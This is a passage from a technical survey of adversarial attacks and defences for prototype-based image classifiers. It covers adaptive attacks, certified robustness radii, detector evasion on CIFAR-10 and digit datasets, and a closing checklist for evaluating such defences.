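Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined this defence and twelve others in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, and found attacks that substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. They began with the network's output scores, which come from its distances to the ten prototypes. The highest score tended to be near 0 and the other nine near −200, because an embedding that lies on its own prototype has a squared distance of 222 to each of the others.

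A standard attack follows the gradient of the softmax loss. If the correct class has a score of 0 and the wrong classes have scores of −200, the softmax gives each wrong class a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The correct class then has a probability of exactly 1, and the loss and its gradient are exactly 0, so the attack has no direction to follow even if an adversarial example lies close by.

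Tramèr and colleagues first divided all the scores by a large constant, which doesn't change the network's predictions because the highest score stays the highest. But accuracy under attack fell from 24% to 18%, which suggests that the earlier attack had been failing for numerical reasons.

They then dropped the softmax and attacked the distances directly. For each wrong class $c$ in turn, the attack searches within the budget for an image $x'$ that minimises

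$$\|h(x')-\mu_c\|^2$$

The attack uses the squared distance between the embedding $h$ and the target $\mu_c$, which is as smooth an objective for the attack as it was for training. Its gradient with respect to the embedding is $2(h-\mu_c)$, which is large when the embedding is far from the target, where the softmax gradient vanishes. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 0.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

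The two papers disagree about what the original tests covered. Tramèr and colleagues write that the defence had no analysis of adaptive attacks and that its evaluation maximised the softmax loss. Pang and colleagues say they replaced the softmax loss with distances when they attacked their own networks. The code they released, *Max Mahalanobis Training*, uses the softmax loss in its attacks unless the user edits one of its functions.

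Even the distance attacks that Pang and colleagues describe have weaknesses. Their untargeted version moves the embedding as far as possible from the correct prototype. An embedding can get far from its own prototype without approaching any other, as the point (9, −2) shows, so this attack can achieve its objective without changing the label. Their targeted version minimises the distance to one wrong prototype, essentially the same quantity that Tramèr and colleagues used, but the reported accuracy was still 26.6% after 50 steps. Part of the gap between the two papers' results probably comes from the number of targets, since an attacker who tries all nine wrong classes needs only one of them to work.

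In the original experiments, Pang and colleagues also ran an attack that estimates gradients from queries alone. Accuracy was 57% when each estimate used 128 samples, 41% with 4,096 and 37% with 8,192. It was approaching the accuracy under PGD, which they took as evidence of real robustness. But accuracy was still falling at the largest sample size they tried, so the experiment did not show how low an attacker could push it.

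### Two related defences

Mustafa and colleagues introduced the prototype conformity loss in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They applied it at several depths of the network, each with its own learned prototypes, so that the classes separate before the last layer. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-110 with the softmax loss for 200 epochs, then added the prototype conformity loss for another 300.

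The network trained with prototype conformity loss classified 27.2% of images correctly under ten steps of PGD with perturbations of up to 0.03, compared with 0.01% for ordinary training. Other distance losses applied at the same positions in the network gave 25.5% (triplet loss), 24.5% (a loss on pairs of images) and 6.9% (centre loss). Adding attacked images to the training data raised the accuracy with prototype conformity loss to 46.7%.

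Mustafa and colleagues also attacked the full training loss, including the prototypes, and accuracy barely changed, at 27.1% for the network trained without attacked images and 44.8% for the one trained with them. But that loss compares the correct prototype with the average of all the others, so attacking it does not steer an embedding towards a particular wrong prototype, as the attack that broke the Max-Mahalanobis defence did. The attack also used only ten steps. In the tests by Pang and colleagues, accuracy under a targeted attack was 48.7% after ten steps and 26.6% after fifty.

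Another odd result is that clean accuracy rose from 90.5% to 91.9% when the training data included attacked images. Such training usually lowers clean accuracy by several points, and Pang and colleagues saw a drop from 92.9% to 83.7% with the softmax loss. The attacks used in training may have been too weak to make the task much harder.

Serban, Poll and Visser (2021), in *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness*, returned to fixed prototypes. They start with one point per class in a 100-dimensional output space and run 100 steps of gradient descent to push the points apart. The network then learns to minimise

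$$\sum_i \big(1-d(h(x_i),\mu_{y_i})\big)^2$$

The term $d$ is described as a distance, but the loss would then be lowest one unit away from the prototype. The formula makes more sense if $d$ is a similarity with a maximum of 1, such as cosine similarity.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way classified 92.0% of clean images correctly, 51.3% under 20 steps of PGD and 48.4% under 100 steps. This robust accuracy would be comparable to that of networks trained on attacked images, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the network scored 71.7% on clean images and 20.5% under 20 steps. But the results were sensitive to the settings. In a preliminary test with 100 passes through the data, doubling the output from 100 to 200 dimensions lowered robust accuracy from 48.7% to 38.7% and left clean accuracy unchanged.

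Serban and colleagues report that the network kept more than 60% of its robust accuracy when they doubled the attack budget to 16/255, which they present as a strength. That would mean a robust accuracy of at least 31%. Pang and colleagues measured only 16% to 22% at the same budget for softmax networks trained on attacked images. Serban's network was not trained on attacked images, so its higher accuracy more likely means that the attack was not working properly. The tests used standard PGD and adversarial examples transferred from another network, neither of which targets each wrong prototype in turn.

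Robustness figures published in this period generally fell under better attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if it withstands all of them. They applied it to more than 50 published models, and all but one were less robust than reported, often by more than ten percentage points. The robustness claims for prototype conformity and repulsive prototypes rest on weaker tests than AutoAttack.

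### Distance between prototypes and the reach of an attack

Both defences also rely on an argument that leaves out how far an attack can move an embedding. Mustafa and colleagues state that robustness is guaranteed if the gap between classes exceeds $2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is an upper bound on how far an allowed attack can move an embedding from the centre of the region it can reach. Their loss widens the gap but does not limit $\lambda$. Serban and colleagues expected resistance to larger budgets because the distance between their prototypes exceeds $\epsilon$, but $\epsilon$ limits the change in pixel values, not the change in the network's output.

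Distances in embedding space have no fixed scale, so robustness depends on the distance between prototypes relative to how far an attack can move an embedding. Multiplying every embedding in the running example by ten puts the prototypes 50 apart, but it also makes every movement an attack causes ten times as long, so the same attacks succeed. In the Max-Mahalanobis network, an embedding that starts on its prototype has to move about 7.5 to reach the boundary with another class, yet a change of 8/255 could push nearly every test image across a boundary.

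Neural collapse gives ordinary networks tight classes and evenly spread prototypes without any special loss, so it allows a cleaner test of whether this geometry improves robustness. Papyan and colleagues had suggested that neural collapse helps networks withstand attacks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained two types of image network for 400 passes through CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, long enough to fit the training images perfectly, and then attacked those same images.

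The clean embeddings collapsed as expected, with each class gathered around a common point. Random noise of about the same size as the attack hardly changed this pattern. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to zero and the embeddings of a class's attacked images no longer gathered around any common point.

Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by the class that the network now wrongly assigned to them. The mean embedding of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean prototype of that class, although the lengths varied. The attack had moved the embeddings from one cluster to near another, which Su and colleagues call cluster leaping. The attack was designed only to raise the loss for the correct class, so it could have left the embeddings between clusters.

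They then chose the target classes themselves, attacking images of each class so that the network would assign them to the next class in the list. Every attack succeeded, and the embeddings of the attacked images again pointed towards the target class's prototype, though they were more scattered than those of clean images. The angles between prototypes in these networks were already nearly as wide as possible, so spreading the prototypes further could not have helped.

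#### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training addresses the other half of the ratio. Each step attacks the current network and trains it on the resulting images with their correct labels, so the encoder must learn to keep attacked embeddings on the correct side of the boundary.

When Su and colleagues repeated their experiment with adversarial training, the attacked training images also collapsed. The prototypes computed from clean images pointed in the same directions as those computed from attacked images, though the attacked embeddings scattered more widely around them. On the training images, the nearest-prototype rule was robust to attacks on the network.

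Networks can be robust without this pattern of tight classes and evenly spaced prototypes. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, fits the labels of clean images and penalises differences between the network's predictions for clean and attacked versions. It produces robust networks, but the spread within classes was about ten times as large as with standard adversarial training, and the prototypes did not become evenly spaced. The pattern also does not extend to test images, whose embeddings were even further from it after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

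In earlier layers of the ordinary networks, by contrast, attacked embeddings were about as tightly clustered as clean ones, and a nearest-prototype classifier using an early layer labelled roughly 40% of the attacked images correctly. The attacks targeted the output of the whole network, so they were not designed to push early embeddings towards a wrong prototype. If the early-layer classifier were used as a defence, an attacker who knew about it could target it directly, and its accuracy could fall.

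### Adding prototypes to adversarial training

Combining prototypes with adversarial training might still help if the training limits how far embeddings move. Pang and colleagues added adversarial training to their fixed prototypes. Under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 53.9% with the softmax loss to 55.0% with the prototypes, or from 47.8% to 53.5% when the attacks used in training were targeted. But the same evaluation had overestimated the defence's robustness without adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues also warn that many combined defences are less robust than adversarial training alone. If a new loss makes the training attack fail, the network trains on harmless images and does not learn to resist stronger attacks.

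Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, describe a more carefully tested combination called Adv-DPNP. It learns one prototype per class and also uses the prototypes as the weights of the head, so the two cannot drift apart. All prototypes have a length of 40, and the class probabilities $p$ come from a softmax over the scores $\mu_c^\top h(x)/40$. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the basic loss is

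$$P(x,y) = -\log p(y\mid x)+\frac{\lambda_1}{2}\|h(x)-\mu_y\|^2$$

The first part is the ordinary softmax loss, and the second pulls the embedding towards its prototype. With $x_i'$ as the attacked version of $x_i$, the full loss over $N$ images is

$$L = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[P(x_i,y_i)+P(x_i',y_i)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_i')\big)\Big]-\lambda_3 R$$

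The KL divergence is the consistency penalty from TRADES. The repulsion term $R$ sums the square roots of the absolute coordinate differences between each prototype and its nearest other prototype, then averages the sums over the classes. For the two prototypes in the running example, $R$ is $\sqrt4+\sqrt3$, or about 3.7. The square root makes the repulsion strongest when two prototypes nearly coincide. On CIFAR-10, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_3$ are 0.1 and $\lambda_2$ is 2.

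Pulling the clean and attacked versions of an image towards the same prototype also pulls them towards each other. Pang and colleagues point out, for their own loss, that the two squared distances to the prototype always add up to at least half the squared distance between the two embeddings. This term therefore penalises both the movement an attack causes and the spread of the class.

Training begins each pass through the data by scaling the prototypes back to length 40. For each batch it then proceeds as follows:

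1. PGD takes ten steps against the current network to produce an attacked copy of every image, within a budget of 8/255.
2. The encoder embeds the clean and attacked images, and the method computes the loss.
3. The encoder's parameters change to reduce the whole loss.
4. The prototypes change in response to the clean images and the repulsion term. The gradient from the attacked images does not reach them.

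The last step is meant to keep attacked images from shifting the prototypes. However, the printed algorithm includes the consistency penalty in the prototype update. Because that penalty compares clean predictions with attacked ones, attacked images can still influence the prototypes indirectly.

#### What the prototypes add

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method, using the same general training settings. They measured robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and average accuracy on images corrupted by 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion at five severities.

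| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.78% | 52.75% | 48.20% | 76.16% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 53.18% | 49.00% | 73.84% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 53.68% | 49.18% | 76.73% |

An ordinary network reached 94.39% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.2%, and Adv-DPNP reached 49.2%, so the components it adds contribute about one point. They also add 0.85 points on clean images and 0.57 on corrupted ones. The largest improvement was against a kind of attack not used in training, which limits the total change across all pixels instead of the change to each pixel. Accuracy under the PGD version of this attack rose from 51.0% to 55.1%.

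On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 57.9% to 59.8%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 25.0% to 25.4%. Another variant of adversarial training, which scales embeddings and head weights to unit length, reached 25.7% under AutoAttack.

The prototypes may not account for all of these small gains, because Adv-DPNP differs from standard adversarial training in two other ways: it also trains on clean images, and it uses the consistency penalty from TRADES. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues do not report results with the prototype terms removed. Compared with TRADES, which has both of these features, Adv-DPNP is 3.3 points more accurate on clean images but only 0.2 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

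Other factors can also easily produce differences of this size. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that a slight difference in training settings could change robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by five points. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues followed its recommended settings for every method, which makes their comparison fairer, but they don't report how much the results vary between training runs. For comparison, RobustBench lists a 2020 method that reaches 60.0% robust accuracy at the same budget with a larger network.

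The gains appear to be real robustness and not a failure of the attack. Accuracy under PGD fell only from 53.3% to 52.5% when the number of steps rose from 20 to 500. Accuracy was 53.7% when the attack targeted the softmax loss and 53.4% when it targeted the full Adv-DPNP loss. Accuracy also fell to zero at large perturbation budgets, as it should if the attack works.

The geometry of the embedding space was only loosely related to robustness. With adversarial training, the average angle between a class's head weights and those of its nearest rival was 74 degrees. Adv-DPNP raised it to 95, close to the maximum of 96. It also nearly halved the ratio of within-class to between-class spread for attacked images, from 0.161 to 0.084, but robust accuracy rose by only one point. The ordinary network had the lowest ratio on clean images, 0.029, yet it classified no attacked images correctly.

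## Judging a defence by guarantees and informed attacks

An attack can fail because the defence is robust or because the attack is weak, as the first attacks on the Max-Mahalanobis defence were. A guarantee proves that no change up to a given size can alter the label, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. An informed attack, which searches for the worst case using full knowledge of the defence, gives an upper bound.

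### The guaranteed radius

Take an embedding $h$ whose nearest prototype $\mu^+$ belongs to the right class, and let $\mu^-$ be the nearest prototype of any other class. If an attack moves the embedding by a distance $r$, the triangle inequality limits how far the distances can change. The distance to $\mu^+$ grows by at most $r$, and the distance to any wrong prototype shrinks by at most $r$. The label therefore stays the same as long as

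$$\|h-\mu^+\|+r \;<\; \|h-\mu^-\|-r$$

Solving for $r$ gives the guaranteed radius, also known as the hypothesis margin:

$$\rho = \tfrac12\big(\|h-\mu^-\|-\|h-\mu^+\|\big)$$

In the running example, the point (5,0) of class A is 1 away from its own prototype and 5.66 away from B's, so its guaranteed radius is 2.33. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, prove that the argument works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Squared distances do not satisfy it, so one has to take their square roots first.

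For Euclidean distance there is an exact answer, because the boundary between two prototypes is a flat surface. The distance from $h$ to that surface is

$$\frac{\|h-\mu^-\|^2-\|h-\mu^+\|^2}{2\,\|\mu^+-\mu^-\|}$$

For (5,0) this gives (32 − 1)/10 = 3.1. The exact distance equals $\rho$ times the sum of the distances to the two prototypes, divided by the gap between them, so here $\rho$ is multiplied by 6.66/5. $\rho$ equals the exact distance when the embedding lies on the line segment between the prototypes, and falls further below it as the embedding moves to the side. Suppose an embedding in a larger space lies 20 units from A's prototype, at right angles to the line towards B's. Its distances to the prototypes are 20 and 20.6, so $\rho$ is only 0.31, although the boundary is 2.5 away.

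High-dimensional data usually have a lot of sideways spread, so the simple radius can be much smaller than the exact distance. In a test by Voráček and Hein on handwritten digits, the simple radius averaged 0.39 and the exact distance 1.99. With one prototype per class, the exact distance is the smallest of the distances computed for each wrong class. Several prototypes per class make the boundary angular, so finding the exact distance requires solving small optimisation problems. This took about half a second per digit with 4,000 prototypes.

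Ordinary linear heads also have an exact distance to the decision boundary in embedding space, so such a margin is not specific to prototypes. The distance is the difference between two class scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. For (5,0), the linear classifier equivalent to the two prototypes has scores that differ by 31 and weight vectors whose difference has length 10, which again gives 3.1.

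An attacker, however, changes the input rather than the embedding. If the encoder has a Lipschitz constant $L$, an input change of size $\delta$ moves the embedding by at most $L\delta$. The label cannot change while $L\delta$ is below $\rho$, so the guaranteed radius in the input is $\rho/L$. With a constant of 10, the radius of 2.33 becomes 0.233, and the exact distance of 3.1 becomes 0.31. Khan and colleagues state this as a theorem, which they call "somewhat trivial". *KoALA*'s theorem lacks this step and limits only the change in the embedding.

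These radii measure the total change across all pixel values (the square root of the summed squares), whereas the standard budget limits each value separately. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each of them by 8/255 gives a total change of 1.74. A radius of 0.233 covers a change of only about 1/255 in every value.

### Prototypes that are images

If the prototypes are themselves images and the classifier compares pixels directly, there is no encoder to stretch distances and the guarantee applies to the input at once. The main method of this kind is generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ), which Atsushi Sato and Keiji Yamada introduced in 1995. It replaces Kohonen's update rule with a loss that gradient descent can minimise. If $d^+$ and $d^-$ are the squared distances to the nearest right and wrong prototypes, the loss for one example is

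$$\frac{d^+-d^-}{d^++d^-}$$

This value lies between −1 and 1 and is negative exactly when the classifier is right. For an example of class A, it is −0.13 at (2.5, 1.5) and −0.94 at (5, 0). Each training step moves the nearest prototype of the correct class towards the example and the nearest prototype of any other class away from it. Because of the division, enlarging all distances by the same factor does not lower the loss.

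In *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann trained GLVQ on handwritten digits with 128 prototypes per class. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel, so the guaranteed radius applies directly to the per-pixel budget. The classifier was right on 96.3% of clean digits. At a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the guarantee covered 79.4% of the digits, and PGD left 83.6% correct. Voráček and Hein later narrowed that gap from 4.2 percentage points to 0.3 with a slightly better bound and a stronger attack, so the classifier's robust accuracy is now known almost exactly, which is rare.

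The nearest-prototype rule does not provide this robustness by itself. Saralajew and colleagues also trained prototypes with a softmax over squared distances, much as a prototypical network does. That classifier got 98.3% of clean digits right, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. The GLVQ loss rewards a large difference between the two distances, on which the guarantee depends. The softmax loss is close to zero once the right prototype is moderately closer than the others.

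The accuracy that can be guaranteed also depends on the choice of bound. For total changes of up to 1.58, Saralajew and colleagues could guarantee only 34.4% accuracy for a GLVQ classifier that used Euclidean distance. Voráček and Hein computed the exact distances for the same method and found a robust accuracy of 67.1%. Training prototypes to maximise a closer bound raised robust accuracy to 73.0%, with 97.3% accuracy on clean digits. The best neural network with a non-random guarantee in their comparison reached 62.8% robust accuracy.

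Photographs are much harder, because pixel distances are only weakly related to what a photograph shows. On CIFAR-10, GLVQ classified 40.7% of clean images correctly and had a guarantee at 8/255 for 20.4%.

The guaranteed radius can also serve as a detector. If an input's radius exceeds the budget $\epsilon$, every input within $\epsilon$ of it has the same label, so no attack within the budget can have changed its label. Rejecting every input with a smaller radius therefore catches all successful attacks within the budget. For the digits, Saralajew and colleagues found that this rejected about 20% of clean images at a budget of 0.3, many of them nines that resemble fours. Unlike a distance threshold, this test does not detect unfamiliar inputs. The point (9,−2) is far from both classes, but its radius of 2.5 is larger than that of (5,0) because it is 5 from A's prototype and 10 from B's.

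### Carrying the guarantee through an encoder

Most image classifiers need an encoder, so a guarantee in embedding space can be correct but useless against a pixel attack. Voráček and Hein placed prototypes in the embedding space of AlexNet, an older image network, where distances agree fairly well with human judgements of similarity. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose to 80.3%, and for 40.5% of images they could guarantee the label up to a fixed distance in that space. But pixel attacks reduced accuracy to 49% with changes of up to 1/255, 2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255, because these tiny changes moved the embedding further than the guarantee covered.

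Closing this gap requires an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, because computing the constant exactly is intractable even for networks with two layers. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses a simple upper limit, the product of the layers' constants, but this product grows quickly. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a limit of 1,024, even if no input makes all ten do so at once, and the radius of 2.33 would shrink to 0.002.

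The usual solution is to build every layer so that it cannot stretch distances. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on such networks, which provide a guarantee from a single pass through the network. The designs exclude many standard components, including ordinary attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. They also used to scale badly. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one to two billion parameters and raised guaranteed accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 percentage points over earlier such networks, at a total change of 1.

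*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the radius for these networks from the margin between the highest class score and the next one, so their guarantees do not require prototypes. A nearest-prototype head on the same encoder would also have a guarantee, by the argument above, but its radius would be limited because an encoder with a Lipschitz constant of 1 cannot place two images further apart than they are in pixel space.

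Another approach works with any encoder that produces embeddings of unit length. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, add random noise to many copies of the input and average their embeddings. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged embedding has a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$L=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}$$

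At $\sigma=1$ this is 0.80, so an averaged embedding 0.4 away from the boundary has a guaranteed radius of 0.5 in the input. The method was applied to prototypical networks. The true average is unknown, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and tighter estimates take longer. Certifying one image took 0.04 seconds with 1,000 noisy copies and 4.7 seconds with 100,000.

Their printed formula for the distance to the boundary mistakenly divides by the squared distance between the prototypes, which would give 0.62 for (5,0) instead of 3.1. Here the error understates the guarantee, which is safe, but the formula overstates it when prototypes are less than 1 apart, which is quite possible with unit-length embeddings.

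### A trained limit on stretching

Khan and colleagues tried a cheaper method, which trains an ordinary encoder to stretch distances less. For every training image $x$ they create a neighbour $x'$ by adding random noise, and add a penalty to the loss:

$$\max\big(0,\ \|h(x)-h(x')\|^2-L^2\|x-x'\|^2\big)$$

The penalty is zero if the embedding moves by no more than $L$ times the change in the image. They set $L$ to 0.032 after trying values from 0 to 1. The penalty needs one extra pass through the network per batch, whereas adversarial training needs several forward and backward passes to construct its attacks.

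They trained each encoder with and without the penalty, froze it, and compared three final classifiers on top of it: an ordinary linear head, a linear support vector machine (SVM), and GLVQ with one prototype per class. The prototypes began as training images and stayed in image form, so a person can look at them, and the encoder turned them into embeddings for comparison. The encoders were small, with two or three convolutional layers. Besides the digits and CIFAR-10, the study used Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes.

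The clearest result came from the digits. Under PGD with a per-pixel budget of 0.20, GLVQ with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy, while every model without the penalty had fallen to nearly zero. That budget is large, equivalent to 51/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack gave a more mixed picture across the three datasets:

| GLVQ without → with the penalty | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
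| Clean accuracy | 97.8% → 98.1% | 79.2% → 76.5% | 76.4% → 67.2% |
| Average total change needed to alter the label | 1.57 → 2.93 | 0.194 → 0.194 | 0.387 → 0.414 |

On CIFAR-10, GLVQ with the penalty did best under PGD, but the Carlini–Wagner attack had to change the images by the same amount with and without the penalty. On Imagenette, the difference was within the variation between runs, and the SVM with the penalty did better than GLVQ under PGD while accuracy was still substantial. For the two linear heads on CIFAR-10, the paper reports clear gains from the penalty at small budgets in its results section, but no gains in its discussion.

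Khan and colleagues stress that their radius is not certified, because the encoder does not stay within the limit on stretch. At the end of training, 25% of sampled digit pairs, 55% of Imagenette pairs and 95% of CIFAR-10 pairs exceeded that limit. The average stretch on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, two and a half times the target. With ten times the penalty weight, 40% of CIFAR-10 pairs still exceeded the limit, and clean accuracy dropped to 67.0%.

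Even an encoder that passed all these checks would have no guarantee, because random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. Suppose an encoder's output depends on only one direction in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. A random change typically has only 1/55 of its length in that direction, so the encoder could stretch that direction by a factor of 1.8 while the typical stretch measured on random pairs is 0.032.

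GLVQ's advantage over the other heads is also hard to interpret. With one prototype per class and Euclidean distance, a GLVQ head is itself a linear classifier, so all three heads have the same kind of boundary and differ only in their weights. This casts doubt on Khan and colleagues' explanation that GLVQ has a margin the linear head lacks. The FGSM and PGD attacks also used different losses, softmax against the linear heads and GLVQ against the prototypes, so part of the gap may reflect how well each loss guided the attack. Converting the prototypes into an equivalent linear head and attacking all three heads with the same loss would show whether it does.

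### Imitating a clean embedding

For encoders without a useful guarantee, the evidence has to come from attacks. The most direct attack on a detector makes the altered input imitate a clean one. The attacker picks an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and searches within the budget for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|h(x')-h(x_t)\|^2$$

If the two embeddings coincide, everything the defence computes from them is the same as for $x_t$, including the class, the Mahalanobis distance, the variance of the distances to all the classes, and the agreement or disagreement between two distance measures. No new statistic of the same embedding can help. Using several layers helps only to the extent that the earliest of them is harder for the attacker to match, because the later layers compute their activations from the earlier ones.

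The running example shows that a detector may add little protection. Starting from (5,0), the nearest point on the boundary is about (2.5, 1.9). Its squared Mahalanobis distances are 12.9 to A and 8.3 to B, both above the detector's threshold of 5.99, so the detector would flag an attack that stopped there. If the attack continues to (1,2), one of B's training examples, the squared distance to B falls to 3.2 and the detector accepts it. The nearest accepted point with label B is closer, about 3.5 from the start, compared with 3.1 for the boundary, so the detector lengthens the attack by only about a tenth.

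Tramèr and colleagues used this approach in 2020 against detectors that examine class scores or embeddings. One of these detectors, by Kevin Roth and colleagues, adds noise to the input and checks whether the class scores change more than they would for a clean image. Roth and colleagues had reported detecting 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the attacks they tested left obvious traces. PGD produces images that the model classifies with unusually high confidence, while attacks that minimise the change to the image stop unusually close to the decision boundary, where noise easily alters the prediction.

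The imitation attack avoids both problems by copying the class scores of a clean image. It fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the attacked images with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. The detector still caught some because it also measures the response to noise, which the scores of a single image do not determine. When Tramèr and colleagues matched the scores averaged over noisy copies, the detector caught none of the attacked images, though it still flagged some clean ones.

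They had the same success with a complicated defence by Yingzhen Li and colleagues, which passes images through a pretrained encoder and then three further networks, and rejects those with unusual class probabilities. They ignored nearly all of this and matched the encoder's output to that of a clean image from another class. The attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10.

A detector can also combine tests that seem to conflict. Shengyuan Hu and colleagues required an image's prediction to be stable under noise, which favours images far from the decision boundary, but also to change within a few attack steps, which favours images close to it. *KoALA*'s two distance measures follow a similar idea. To attack Hu's detector, Tramèr and colleagues made a confidently misclassified image, then searched along the straight line back to the original for a point that passed both tests. This reduced accuracy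 on CIFAR-10 to zero, with none of the attacks detected.

#### Inputs of unknown classes

Attackers can make an image of an unknown class look familiar in the same way. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* describes tests on a large vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the unknown classes. The attack followed the gradient of the detection score for 30 small steps. With a change of at most 1/255 per pixel value, the AUROC fell as follows:

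| Score | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| Highest softmax probability | 94.28% | 27.48% |

Plain Mahalanobis distance and softmax probability each scored the altered images as more normal than genuine CIFAR-100 images more than half the time. Relative Mahalanobis distance was much more resistant. However, the test used only 128 images and one simple attack, so the 71.84% result doesn't show how far a better attack could get. Averaging the scores of several networks also made the attack harder.

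The attack also works in the other direction. A tiny change to a photograph of a crab, one of the known classes, moved its score into the range typical of unknown classes. An attacker could use this to make a service reject legitimate images.

#### Why adversarial training makes imitation harder

An imitation attack must move the embedding into the neighbourhood of another class, and adversarial training reduces how far a permitted change to the image can move it. If an attack could move the embedding at (5,0) by only 2 units, it could reach neither the boundary nor any point that a detector would accept as B. Tramèr and colleagues expect the imitation attack to fail against a detector built on an adversarially trained network, but they did not test this. They cite a 2019 finding by Logan Engstrom and colleagues that attackers struggle to make such a network give an image the class scores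 of an image from another class.

A detector on a robust network would add protection only against inputs that cross the boundary but don't get close enough to the other class to pass the detector. In the running example, it would help only against attacks that can move the embedding by more than 3.1 but less than about 3.5.

### A checklist for testing a prototype defence

The following tests cover the weaknesses that have most often made prototype defences look stronger than they are.

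1. **Attack the distances themselves.** The attack should minimise the distance to a wrong prototype, without a softmax in between and without any term that plays no part in the decision. Khan and colleagues report making this mistake. In preliminary experiments with $L=1$, they left their Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack was trying to increase. The penalty worked against the attack, and the network appeared much more robust than it was. An earlier conference paper, Khalid and Paaßen, in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, also used $L=1$ and reported gains against single-step attacks, although the later study found the penalty almost inactive at any $L$ above about 0.7. The later study does not say whether the mistake affected those published results.

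2. **Attack the classifier and the detector together.** An attacked image counts as a success only if the network misclassifies it and the detector accepts it. For a detector that thresholds the distance to the nearest prototype, one objective can achieve both, because approaching a wrong prototype first changes the label and then lowers the detector's score. Loss functions with many parts are harder to use. The test that Hu and colleagues had designed against their own detector added up four terms, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one of them had drowned out the rest. If an informed attack does no better than one that ignores the defence, it is probably badly designed.

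3. **Try every wrong class.** An attack on ten classes should make nine attempts per image, one for each wrong prototype, and keep any that succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a defence by Xuwang Yin and colleagues, which trains a separate detector for each class on attacked images. The original test tried to fool all the wrong detectors at once, although an attacker has to fool only the one for the predicted class. Attacking one class at a time reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, at a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images.

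4. **Use a standard attack suite.** AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, a search for the smallest change that crosses a boundary, and an attack that only sends queries. One of the PGD versions uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the class scores, which is useful for prototype networks, whose scores can differ by hundreds. To run it on prototypes, Voráček and Hein used the negative distance to the nearest prototype of each class as that class's score. Khan and colleagues did not use AutoAttack and ran PGD from only one random starting point, so their figures may still fall. The suite is a minimum, however. Tramèr and colleagues completely broke two defences that AutoAttack had only partly broken, and it cannot be applied directly to detectors.

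5. **Report false alarms on clean and corrupted data.** A detection rate means little without the share of legitimate inputs rejected at the same threshold, both overall and for each class. The test should include noisy images, compressed images and new subjects, because a change of subject alone made one prototype detector flag 95 of 100 clean photographs.

6. **Compare with the same network without prototypes.** The comparison should keep the encoder, the training time and the strength of the attack the same, and it should include adversarial training if the defence does. An added component can make a robust network weaker. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which had a reported robust accuracy of 50.0% when combined with adversarial training. An attack that averaged gradients over many nearby inputs reduced this to 0.16%. Another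 defence, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, fell to 32% with adversarial training, while the same type of network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%.
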